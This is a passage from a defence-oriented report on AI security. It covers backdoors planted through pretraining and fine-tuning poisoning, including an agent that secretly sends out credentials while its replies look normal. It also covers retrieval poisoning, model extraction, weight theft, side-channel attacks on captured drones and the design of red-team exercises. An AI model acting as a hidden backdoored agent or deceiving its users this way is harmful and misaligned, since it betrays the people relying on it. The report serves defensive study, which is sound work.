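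Whether the poison then has any effect depends on its purpose. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a rival. After fine-tuning on clean data, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million weights or more kept less than 15%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. When a poisoned agent encountered the trigger, it could run a command that downloaded and started the attacker's program.

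With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent did this at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The trigger in those tests was an ordinary file path that a victim's own request might contain. When the trigger was a rare string instead, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%.

That 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Harmful backdoors therefore seem to need far more poisoned documents than backdoors that produce gibberish, at least in small models. At the rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, getting 500,000 documents into a dataset through comments would require attempts on nearly 400 million pages. A government could run its own websites instead, but their content would still have to pass the developers'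 filters.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning suits an attacker better, because the datasets are smaller and a contractor's employee may be able to edit them directly. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset, even as the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested a backdoor that made a model answer one named user in German. Without clean data, a small Gemma model failed to learn the backdoor from 15,000 poisoned examples and needed about 50,000. In another set of runs, 1,500 poisoned examples were enough for peak success rates of 42% to 62%, with up to 400,000 clean examples alongside them. With only 500 poisoned examples, enough clean data weakened the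 backdoor. A contractor who suspects a batch of data should therefore remove it, since diluting it may not work.

Testers cannot rely on a model's answers to reveal tampering. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent (one whose weights anyone can download) that researchers fine-tuned to send out login credentials when the date in its setup matched a trigger. The user got the same reply whether or not the agent sent the credentials. To catch this, testers have to log every tool call and compare it with the request. They should also run the same tasks on the original and fine-tuned models while varying dates, user names and other settings that normally stay fixed.

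### Model files that run code

A model file should contain only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but some formats can also hold instructions. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to save models, stores a series of steps for rebuilding the saved object, and a step can call almost any function on the computer. If an attacker adds a malicious step, it runs as soon as someone loads the file. This is a model serialisation attack, one of the threats that section 1512 names. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats such code as ordinary malware, for which scanning and standard software security are the first defence.

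Safer formats leave out the instructions. A safetensors file, for example, has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The loading program only has to read them. An office can refuse pickle files and convert any it needs on an isolated computer. Congress has ordered DoD to set up a task force on isolated environments for AI work, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those environments would be a good place to open unfamiliar models.

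Restricting what a risky format can do is less reliable. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a loading mode that is supposed to accept weights and reject code. In April 2025, its developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a malicious file run code even in that mode and was fixed in version 2.6. Scanners can also be bypassed, because they look for known dangerous function calls, which an attacker can disguise.

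A digital signature lets the buyer detect changes made to the file after the supplier signed it. The supplier computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key, and the buyer checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who replaces a model on a download site can usually replace the hash posted next to it, but cannot forge the signature without the secret key. The drone should check the signature every time it loads the model, because an attacker could use a compromised maintenance laptop to swap the file long after delivery. Like a matching hash, a valid signature does not rule out a backdoor.

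### Serving and tool-connection software

If DoD runs the staff assistant on its own servers, it needs a program to load the model and handle requests, such as the popular vLLM. In 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32444, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. An optional component for spreading work across several machines accepted pickled data over an unprotected network connection, so anyone who could reach that connection could run code on the server. An intruder who does this can read every prompt and change the model in memory without altering the signed file on disk.

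CVE-2025-6514, also from 2025, affected mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications to tools on other computers. The flaw, which had a severity score of 9.6, let a malicious tool server run commands on the computer that contacted it.

Both flaws have patches, and an office with an accurate inventory can find affected versions in minutes. The urgency depends on whether the vulnerable part is switched on and who can reach it. Until they install the patches, administrators can block outside access to the serving program's internal connections and let the assistant contact only approved tool servers.

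### The retrieval database

An attacker who cannot change the model can still change the documents it receives. When someone asks the staff assistant a question, retrieval software picks the few documents that most resemble the question and passes them to the model. An attacker can write documents that match an expected question so closely that they make up most of the ones retrieved. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports research in which five planted documents per question were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. A false statement in a plausible document is enough, without any hidden instructions.

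According to ExecutiveGov, a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda has tried to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda, and Atlantic Council researchers found popular chatbots citing its sites. An assistant that uses web results could pick up the same material.

This kind of poisoning is easier to repair than a backdoor, because deleting a false document removes its influence on later answers. Since finding the document is harder than deleting it, the office should limit who can add files, keep a log of edits, and show users which documents each answer relied on. It can also ask the assistant a fixed set of questions every day and investigate any answer that changes without a good reason.

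### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

DoD often receives a model without its training data, so it has to examine the weights or the model's behaviour. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, studied this problem in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020 and whose final report came out in January 2026. Research teams received a mix of clean and backdoored models and had to tell them apart. IARPA scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

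The two main ways to check a model for a backdoor are weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored models. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when testers have similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion resembles the search for an adversarial patch. Software looks for a small pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many pictures. If a very small pattern is enough to produce one particular answer, it may be the trigger. Trigger inversion requires much more computing than weight analysis, and it can fail if the trigger is large, varied or similar to normal data.

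A team at Purdue University adapted the idea to language models by searching for the response the attacker planted. Its program tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of that response. A backdoored model given the correct first token tends to generate the rest, even when the prompt has no trigger.

The best trigger-inversion results that Reese and colleagues list for object detection, the task closest to the drone's, were 0.96 in 2022 and 0.93 in 2023. The best result on network-traffic models was only 0.71. Two teams had perfect scores on language models in 2024, but the triggers in those models worked more than 95% of the time. On a set of 12 models with less reliable triggers, the four detectors that had scored perfectly gave very mixed results, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with text models, weaker triggers had made little difference. The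 poor results matter more than the perfect scores because an attacker who can try many times doesn't need a trigger that works every time.

TrojAI's detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were trained on, and adapting them to a new type of model took substantial work. The programme did not cover agents or models with more than about 7 billion weights. Its methods are therefore more useful for the drone, for which an office could train dozens of small models, some clean and some backdoored, and tune a detector on them.

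Microsoft has built a scanner for language models based on three signs of a backdoor. Backdoored models tend to reproduce pieces of the poisoned training data, pay unusual attention to the trigger, and respond even to partial versions of it. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised and then tests fragments of it as possible triggers. Microsoft tried it on open models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms.

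The scanner needs the weights, so DoD cannot run it on a closed model unless the supplier agrees. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images. Other search tools may find only phrases similar to the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a search of a publicly available backdoored model ranked such phrases first, but none of them activated the backdoor.

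### Why a clean test does not prove that a model is clean

Ordinary performance tests rarely reveal backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned agents also never ran the attacker's command during a set of ordinary command-line tasks.

Testers also have almost no chance of finding a trigger by guessing at random. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 125 trillion possibilities, and a team that tested a million a day would need more than 340,000 years to try them all. Part of a trigger sometimes works, which makes some backdoors easier to find. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal.

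A good detector still provides some evidence. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a backdoor before the test, *d* the share of backdoored models that the detector catches, and *f* the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. If the detector finds nothing, the remaining chance of a backdoor is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of clean models. A clean result lowers the risk of a backdoor to about one in 9,000. An alarm is harder to use, because more than 99% of flagged models would be clean. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of military models have backdoors. The detection rate is also doubtful, since an attacker can test a backdoor against public detectors before releasing it.

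Some alarms will come from flaws that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut in the same way as a planted trigger, so the office should treat it as a vulnerability even if the supplier did nothing wrong.

Engineers who find a backdoor may not be able to remove it. TrojAI's teams could make backdoors less effective but could not guarantee a clean model. The safest response is usually to replace the model. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run and granting as few permissions as possible, which limits the harm even if nobody finds the trigger.

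### DeepSeek and other foreign models

Section 1532 of the 2026 defence authorisation act gave DoD 30 days to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or any company that High Flyer supports or owns at least 20% of. Contractors also may not use this AI in their work for DoD. The Secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations and critical missions.

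The compulsory ban is narrower than the Congressional Research Service's summary suggests. AGORA's text of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* only requires the Secretary to "consider" guidance excluding other companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or controlled by those countries. If he issues the guidance, contractors must follow it as well. The compulsory ban therefore covers models made by DeepSeek but not those made by Alibaba.

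The law also covers "successor" AI without defining the term, and the law firm Freshfields warns in *AI Supply Chain and Security* that this could raise complex questions. An obvious one is whether the law covers an American company's product built on DeepSeek's weights. Contractors have good reason to find out, since Freshfields expects that they will have to certify compliance and will face fraud claims if their certification is wrong.

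The best argument for the ban is that a developer has far more control over a model than someone who posts comments on websites. The developer can choose the training data, edit the weights and test the result against every public detector. A government that can pressure the developer may gain the same control. A buyer cannot rule out tampering by inspecting the weights. In the earlier calculation, if the chance of a backdoor were one in 20 instead of one in 1,000, a clean scan would still leave a risk of about one in 170. That risk is high for a model that labels targets, especially when DoD has alternatives.

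As Freshfields points out, the ban resembles the 2019 restrictions on Huawei equipment, but AI models differ in that weights running on an isolated DoD server cannot send data to China unless the system around them provides a connection. The risk of leaks is much greater with an app hosted in China or an agent that has internet access. However, a backdoor that makes an image model overlook a vehicle works without any connection.

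A model's origin shows who had the opportunity to tamper with it, but not whether they did. American models could also have been tampered with. Their developers train on the public web, where foreign governments can publish whatever they like, and a foreign service could recruit their employees. A programme office should run the same checks on American models as on foreign ones.

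## Measuring whether a model can be copied or stolen

An enemy can still obtain all or part of a model that passes every check for tampering. A programme office should test for four kinds of loss separately, because each needs its own measurements and defences.

| Loss | What the attacker gets | What the attacker needs | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional copy | Another model that gives similar answers | Many queries and some computing power | Queries needed, and agreement with the original |
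| Exact recovery | Some or all of the weights, worked out from the answers | Detailed numerical outputs | Share of the weights recovered, and the error |
| Weight theft | The model file itself | A way into the servers, an insider or a captured drone | Who can read the file, and how far a red team gets |
| Training-data leakage | Training pictures or documents, or facts about them | Queries or, better, the weights | How often the model gives away test records |

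Functional copying and exact recovery are both forms of model extraction.

### Solving for the weights

The simplest case of exact recovery is logistic regression, a model with one weight for each input. An office might use one to score how suspicious a login is. If the inputs are *x*₁ to *x_d*, the weights *w*₁ to *w_d* and the constant β, the model returns the probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w_d x_d* + β)).

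Rearranging gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w_d x_d* + β.

The attacker chooses the inputs and the service returns *p*, so each query gives one linear equation. The equations have *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to find them, as long as no equation follows from the others.

A model with two inputs therefore takes three queries. Suppose the service returns 0.622 for the inputs (0, 0). Then β = ln(0.622/0.378), or about 0.5. If it returns 0.924 for (1, 0), the logarithm is 2.5, and subtracting β gives *w*₁ = 2. If it returns 0.378 for (0, 1), the logarithm is −0.5, and subtracting β gives *w*₂ = −1. The attacker can now compute the model's answer for any input.

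Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on Amazon's machine-learning service to copy models they had trained themselves. Copying a digit classifier took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

A neural network's equations are much harder to solve because they are not linear. Even a toy network with 20 hidden units took an average of 54,100 queries, according to *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017). So an enemy is unlikely to recover the drone's millions of weights exactly from its answers alone.

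### Recovering part of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that the interfaces of commercial language models leaked some weights. The attack exploited the model's last layer. This layer multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix with *h* columns and one row per token, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Vocabularies are much larger than *h*, so the lists of scores cannot vary freely. Once an attacker has collected *h* independent lists, every further list is a combination of those.

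The attacker sends random prompts, collects the list of output scores the model returns for each, and counts how many lists it takes before new ones stop adding information. That count gives *h*, the width of the model's hidden layers. For Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion weights, the count was 2,048, which is the true value of *h*. The attacker can also use the lists to recover the last layer's matrix, but only multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

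Commercial interfaces did not return full lists of scores, but some returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and let users raise or lower the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues could rebuild a full list from many queries by raising different tokens into the top few and correcting for the change. They recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured only *h*, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000.

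OpenAI had approved the work in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. They also warned the other affected services. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. It has 32,000 × 4,096 weights in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama, or about 2% of the total, and its share falls to 0.4% in the 65-billion-weight version. Carlini and colleagues explain that earlier methods for recovering whole networks do not scale to commercial language models, partly because they change the input by tiny amounts, which is impossible with tokens. The finding was more important as a warning, since many people had assumed that a model behind an interface leaked no weights.

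### Measuring a functional copy

Most attackers don't need the original weights if they can train a model that behaves similarly. To do this, they send inputs to the original model, record its answers, and use them as training labels.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two goals for a copy. One is accuracy, which means doing the task as well as the original does, and the other is fidelity, which means giving the same answer as the original on every input, even when that answer is wrong. A commercial rival mainly wants accuracy, while an enemy who wants to hide trucks from a drone wants fidelity, because he plans to exploit the drone's mistakes.

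A copy can be as accurate as the original and still have low fidelity. If each model classifies 95% of pictures correctly, they might agree on anywhere from 90% to 100% of pictures, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Testers should therefore compare the two models' answers directly. Tramèr and colleagues did this both on realistic data and on inputs drawn at random from all possible inputs, since a copy can match well on ordinary inputs and poorly elsewhere. For the drone, testers should also report agreement separately for frames that contain vehicles. If 95% of frames contain no vehicles, a copy that never reports one could still agree with the original on about 95% of all frames.

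In a practical test, the copying team works with increasing query limits, for example 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and measures how often its copy agrees with the original at each limit. The team then optimises adversarial patterns on each copy and tries them on the original. It needs to compare the results with those from patterns made using the original's real weights and patterns made on a substitute model trained without querying the original.

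An attack may work well even without a copy of the model. In the RAND experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker with no inside knowledge did about 85% as much damage to the classifier's accuracy as one who had the weights. If a copy made from 100,000 queries raises that to 90%, blocking those queries protects very little, and the office should spend its money on making the model harder to fool.

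### Distillation and the dispute with China

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes a security matter when someone distills another company's model on a large scale and against the terms of use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic identified the companies through internet addresses, payment details and other account data. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports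 to China, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its account is far more detailed than most such accusations.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory that accused those three companies, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies gave no direct evidence of state direction and wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

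In talks with American officials in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation, notes that distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The accusers' position is also awkward because artists, authors and publishers are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

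There is strong evidence of large-scale collection, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much of a model's ability came from them. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier collects and how much computing power it has. Copying a narrow skill may take very little data. Reuters describes a 2024 project in which Shanghai researchers started from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 training examples to improve an Alibaba model.

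DoD's technology chief, Emil Michael, told the Senate in May 2026 that distilled copies lose their guard rails and could help with cyber, biological or chemical weapons, The Cipher Brief reports. For a programme office, the more immediate problem is that an adversary can use a copy to practise attacks. The supplier may notice an adversary practising on its own service, but it won't see one who runs a copy on his own computers and uses its weights to search for attacks. Google has documented similar extraction attempts against Gemini, the first model on DoD's portal, according to Just Security.

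### Theft of the weights

An attacker who steals the model file gets an exact copy without querying the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard work on preventing this, draws on interviews with 32 experts. It lists 38 ways to steal a frontier model's weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery, and using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods in the real world.

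The RAND team also described five levels of security. A system at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and one at level 4 can stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. Level 5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. A model that labels targets for the US military could easily be a top priority for a foreign intelligence service, so defence programmes face the kind of attack that level 5 is meant to stop.

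RAND's experts strongly agreed on the value of confidential computing, in which the processor keeps the weights encrypted even while using them, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. They disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most, and about whether limiting how fast data can leave the system is worthwhile. Such a limit can give defenders time to notice the theft of a large model, since copying one terabyte of weights at one megabyte a second takes nearly 12 days. At that speed, an image model with 10 million weights stored as 8-bit numbers, which takes up 10 megabytes, could be copied in ten seconds, so not all of RAND's advice on frontier models applies to the drone.

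An office can measure how exposed a model is to theft by counting the copies of its file and the people, programs and backup systems that can read each one. Forgotten copies count too, because a thief who takes one from a contractor's test server can avoid the protection around the main copy. The office should then ask a red team to steal a harmless dummy file of the same size and record how long it takes anyone to notice.

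Protecting the file does not protect the know-how behind it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, explain that useful techniques are often compact enough to leak through a conversation or a conference talk. An engineer who mentions which published design the drone's model uses reveals information that helps with the next attack.

### What a captured drone gives away

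If a drone stores its model's weights unencrypted on a memory card, whoever picks up the drone can copy them in minutes. Encrypting the card stops this if the key isn't stored next to the weights. But a drone that has to start up by itself, with no radio link, must carry its own key.

Secure hardware can keep that key inside a chip that releases it only to software with a valid signature. The attacker then has to break into the chip, try to read the weights from memory once the processor has decrypted them, or measure the processor from the outside.

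*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that recovers a model's weights from a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for running AI on devices. The attacker holds a probe close to the graphics processor, feeds the model known inputs, and records the electromagnetic signal while the processor multiplies those inputs by the weights. Software predicts how the signal should vary between inputs for each value a weight might have. The value whose prediction best matches the recordings is probably correct. The researchers recorded about 15 million signals over ten days.

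This attacker must already know the model's design, but that may not be much of an obstacle. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) easily distinguished 15 popular image-model designs using emissions from the same computer. A commercial board on a laboratory bench is an easier target than a damaged drone with shielding, so ten days is only a rough guide, though a state laboratory could spend months on the attack.

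Someone who captures a drone may not need the weights to copy its model. If the drone still runs and the captor can read its labels, he can show it pictures of his choice. At 30 frames a second, that is about 2.6 million queries a day, far more than an enemy could make to a drone in flight. Encryption does not prevent this. The drone would have to keep the model from running until an authorised operator unlocked it.

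Erasure works best on the key, because a chip can destroy a few bytes almost instantly, and the encrypted file is useless without them. Deciding when to erase the key is difficult. A crash may cut the power before the erasure runs. If losing the radio link triggers the erasure, an enemy can disable the drone's model by jamming. Crews can instead load the key just before launch and keep it only in memory that empties when the power goes off. However, a drone that lands with its battery intact still has the key, and crews have to manage keys in the field.

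The office can test this by giving a hardware laboratory two drones, one switched off and one still running after a simulated crash. The useful results are how many days the laboratory needs to extract the weights, what equipment it uses, and whether it can query the model without extracting them.

### Leakage of training data

Weights can contain traces of the training data. The drone's training pictures might reveal which enemy vehicles DoD has photographed and from where. A staff assistant fine-tuned on internal documents might repeat parts of them to someone who isn't cleared to read them.

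Tramèr and colleagues found that stealing a model can also expose its training data. In an extreme case, kernel logistic regression, the model stores some of its training examples, so anyone who extracts it learns a lot about them. The researchers add that many attacks on training data work better with white-box access, so a stolen model can help an attacker recover the data it was trained on.

To measure leakage, developers can put unique invented records into the training data and later try to make the model repeat them. They can also test whether outsiders can tell which records the model trained on. They set aside similar records that the model never saw, then let an attacker use the model's confidence to guess which records were in the training data. If the attacker correctly identifies 60% of the training records but also wrongly picks 10% of the others, the model is leaking information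 about its training data. If the two percentages were equal, the attacker would be doing no better than chance.

The most dependable defence is to keep secrets out of the model's weights. A document in the retrieval database can have its own access rules, and an administrator can delete it. If the model is trained on the document instead, every user queries weights that the document influenced, and removing that influence may require retraining.

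### Defences against copying

Rate limits cap the number of queries an account can make. They work badly when an attacker can easily get many accounts. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could exceed. Rate limits should work better on a DoD portal, where each account belongs to an identified person and an attacker would have to steal thousands of logins.

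Coarser outputs give the attacker less information per query. In the logistic regression example, rounding the probabilities to two decimal places changes the attacker's estimate of *w*₁ only from 2 to 1.95, and extra queries would reduce the error. Removing the probabilities is more effective. Tramèr and colleagues could still make copies that matched the original on over 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. However, an operator who sees only "truck" cannot tell a confident label from a doubtful one. Suppliers of language models also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is valuable training material, but this can fail too. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that let researchers move hidden reasoning between OpenAI models.

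Defenders monitor queries for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill, or new accounts that reach their maximum usage at once. Distillers respond by mixing their requests with ordinary traffic. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

The US agencies also recommend that suppliers quietly give worse or altered answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that every false alarm means an ordinary customer gets worse answers without knowing it. This could be dangerous for DoD, because a headquarters that sends thousands of similar requests during a crisis might look like a distiller. A red team might too, and its test results would then not apply to the model other users get. A DoD contract should forbid such silent changes on government accounts.

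A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's answers that a copy tends to pick up in training. Some owners instead train the model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs and then check whether a suspected copy gives them too. Both methods can help a company prove copying but don't prevent it, and further training may remove the pattern. A watermark is little use against an enemy army, which won't submit its models for inspection. Training a model to give odd answers to secret inputs technically creates a backdoor, so the supplier should tell DoD about it before someone finds it in a scan.

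### After a loss

When a drone goes down and nobody recovers it, the programme office should assume that the enemy has its model's weights, unless hardware tests give good reason to think otherwise. For a hosted model, the office depends on the supplier to report a theft, and one proposal would give suppliers 72 hours to do so. Once the weights are stolen or presumed stolen, any earlier test result that assumed the attacker lacked them is out of date.

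The office should then repeat its tests with full white-box access. For the drone, testers should use the lost weights to optimise new patterns, then fly the drone against them. For the staff assistant, they should let an automated attacker use the weights to search for injections, and restrict the assistant's most dangerous tools until they have the results. Offices that ran white-box tests before fielding will have less to do, since they already know roughly how bad the results will be.

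Replacing the weights helps only if the new model fails in different ways. Before fielding the new model, testers should try the patterns they optimised on the lost one, because the enemy will probably start with those. If most of them still work, retraining has helped very little, and the office will need other protection, such as a second sensor or a person who checks the labels.

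## Testing the whole system under field conditions

A second sensor or an alert operator may catch what a fooled model misses, but testing the model alone cannot show how often this happens. To measure that, a programme office has to let a red team attack the whole system in the field, with its usual crew operating it. DoD has done little of this testing for AI, and its main effort to learn how to do it does not appear to have published any results.

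### Why a flaw may matter less or more than it seems

Suppose a roof panel hides a truck from the drone's image model on 40% of passes. If a thermal camera misses the same truck 20% of the time and the operator watching the video overlooks it half the time, the truck goes unreported on 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 4%, of passes. The flaw is therefore much less serious in the whole system than it looked in the laboratory.

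Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. An operator who is used to the labels may stop looking for unlabeled trucks. If she overlooks 90% of them, the figure rises to about 7%. If the panel also blocks heat, so that the thermal camera misses the truck 80% of the time, the figure rises to 29%.

Flaws that look harmless separately can also be serious in combination. If an enemy jams the drone's radio link, the drone carries on with its own model, as its designers intended. If the enemy puts a misleading pattern on a vehicle, the operator can see the model's mistake in the video. But if the enemy does both, the drone acts on a wrong label with nobody watching. Testers who try the jamming and the pattern separately might find nothing serious.

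*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system built from safe components can still be vulnerable, and that the right controls can make a system secure even when its components are not. The split staff assistant is an example of the second case, since both halves may still obey planted instructions.

### Running a red-team exercise

The exercise starts with a specific question about the mission, such as whether an enemy with commercial equipment could move 20 trucks past two drones in daylight without anyone reporting them. A general question, such as whether the model is robust, is too vague to test.

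The red team and the host organisation then agree on rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues want the host to define the scope, the attacker that the team should imitate and the evidence it should bring back, and to give the team legal protection. In return, the team stays within those limits. For the drone, the rules also need to cover which radio frequencies the team may jam, where an aircraft may crash and who can stop the exercise. For the staff assistant, they should specify whether the team may email real staff and what it must do if it finds real secrets.

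The two sides also have to settle how much the red team knows at the start. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names four levels of access, which correspond roughly to these attackers:

| Access | What the red team has | Attacker it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights and software | An enemy who has extracted them from a captured drone |
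| Grey-box | Some details, such as the model's design | An enemy with a source at the supplier |
| Black-box | The model's answers to queries | An enemy with a captured drone that still runs |
| Hidden-box | Neither the model nor its answers | An enemy who can only watch the drone fly |

Repeating an attack with different levels of access can show the office which secrets are worth protecting. But a team that starts with no access may spend the whole week trying to break in and never test the model. The office can avoid this by giving the team the model's weights on, say, the third day.

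The team's tools may include printed patterns, adversarial inputs, computer intrusion and electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving radios and sensors). Sinha and colleagues note that cyber red teams start with easy flaws because real attackers do. A red team should therefore try netting and stolen passwords before spending weeks optimising a pattern. Software can also search simulated missions for conditions in which the system fails, which is much cheaper than finding them in the field, according to the white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026).

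The defenders, or blue team, should work as they normally would, with the usual hours and number of screens. Only the safety staff need to know when an attack will come, since an operator who expects painted trucks will look for them. Observers record whether anyone notices the attack, how long that takes and what the crew does next.

To measure an attack's effect, the team mixes normal and attacked missions in random order, so that the effect of a change in the weather is not mistaken for that of the attack. Suppose 18 of 20 normal missions succeed, but only nine of 20 attacked missions do. The attack seems to have lowered the success rate by 45 percentage points, but with so few missions the true effect could be from about 20 to 70 points. The team should also record what the attack cost and how long it took to prepare, because an enemy may not be able to repeat a slow and expensive attack.

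The final report should describe the whole chain of attack steps, including those that failed and the defences that stopped them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) warns that an exercise is only a performance if the organisation does not track the findings, act on them and check that its fixes cause no new problems.

### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA launched SABER in March 2025 to build a model red team for AI and work out how DoD should run AI red-team exercises. Bastian found that DoD lacked adequate tools for AI red teaming, tested procedures, a suitable testing ground and guidelines for certifying AI red teams. DoD's cyber testers follow six established phases, from studying a system's security requirements to a full simulated attack, but Bastian found no equivalent for AI.

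DARPA's claim that the risks "remain largely unknown" could mean that they are smaller or larger than research suggests. The solicitation from Bastian's programme treats published results as an upper bound on the risk, because researchers usually assume that the attacker has the model's weights and complete control of its input. However, most researchers study one kind of attack at a time. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian worries about what an adversary could do by combining several, and published results may understate the risk from such combinations.

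In SABER, contractors build attack tools and combine them into one toolkit. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the results. Other research teams supply the vehicles, which are types DoD could deploy within one to three years.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Small helicopter-type drone |
| Mission | Cross terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
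| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar and radar | Cameras and thermal |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed | Make more missions fail |
| Months of the programme | 5–13 | 14–22 |

Each exercise consists of four experiments, each lasting about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The first uses only existing tools, to give a baseline. The solicitation rules out giving the red team passwords, model weights or planted backdoors in advance, though DARPA plans to vary the team's level of access to see how much difference it makes. A person supervises each vehicle, and the red team has to deal with several sensors at once.

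The red team is allowed to break into a computer to copy the weights or corrupt data used for retraining. It is not allowed to take over the steering directly, because that would be an ordinary cyberattack. This limit is sensible for research into AI flaws, but a programme office should drop it in its own tests, since an enemy will not follow it. SABER also excludes generative AI, so it will not show how reliable the staff assistant is in a busy headquarters. It does not cover defence either, although the red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers.

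DARPA scores the red team with the formula

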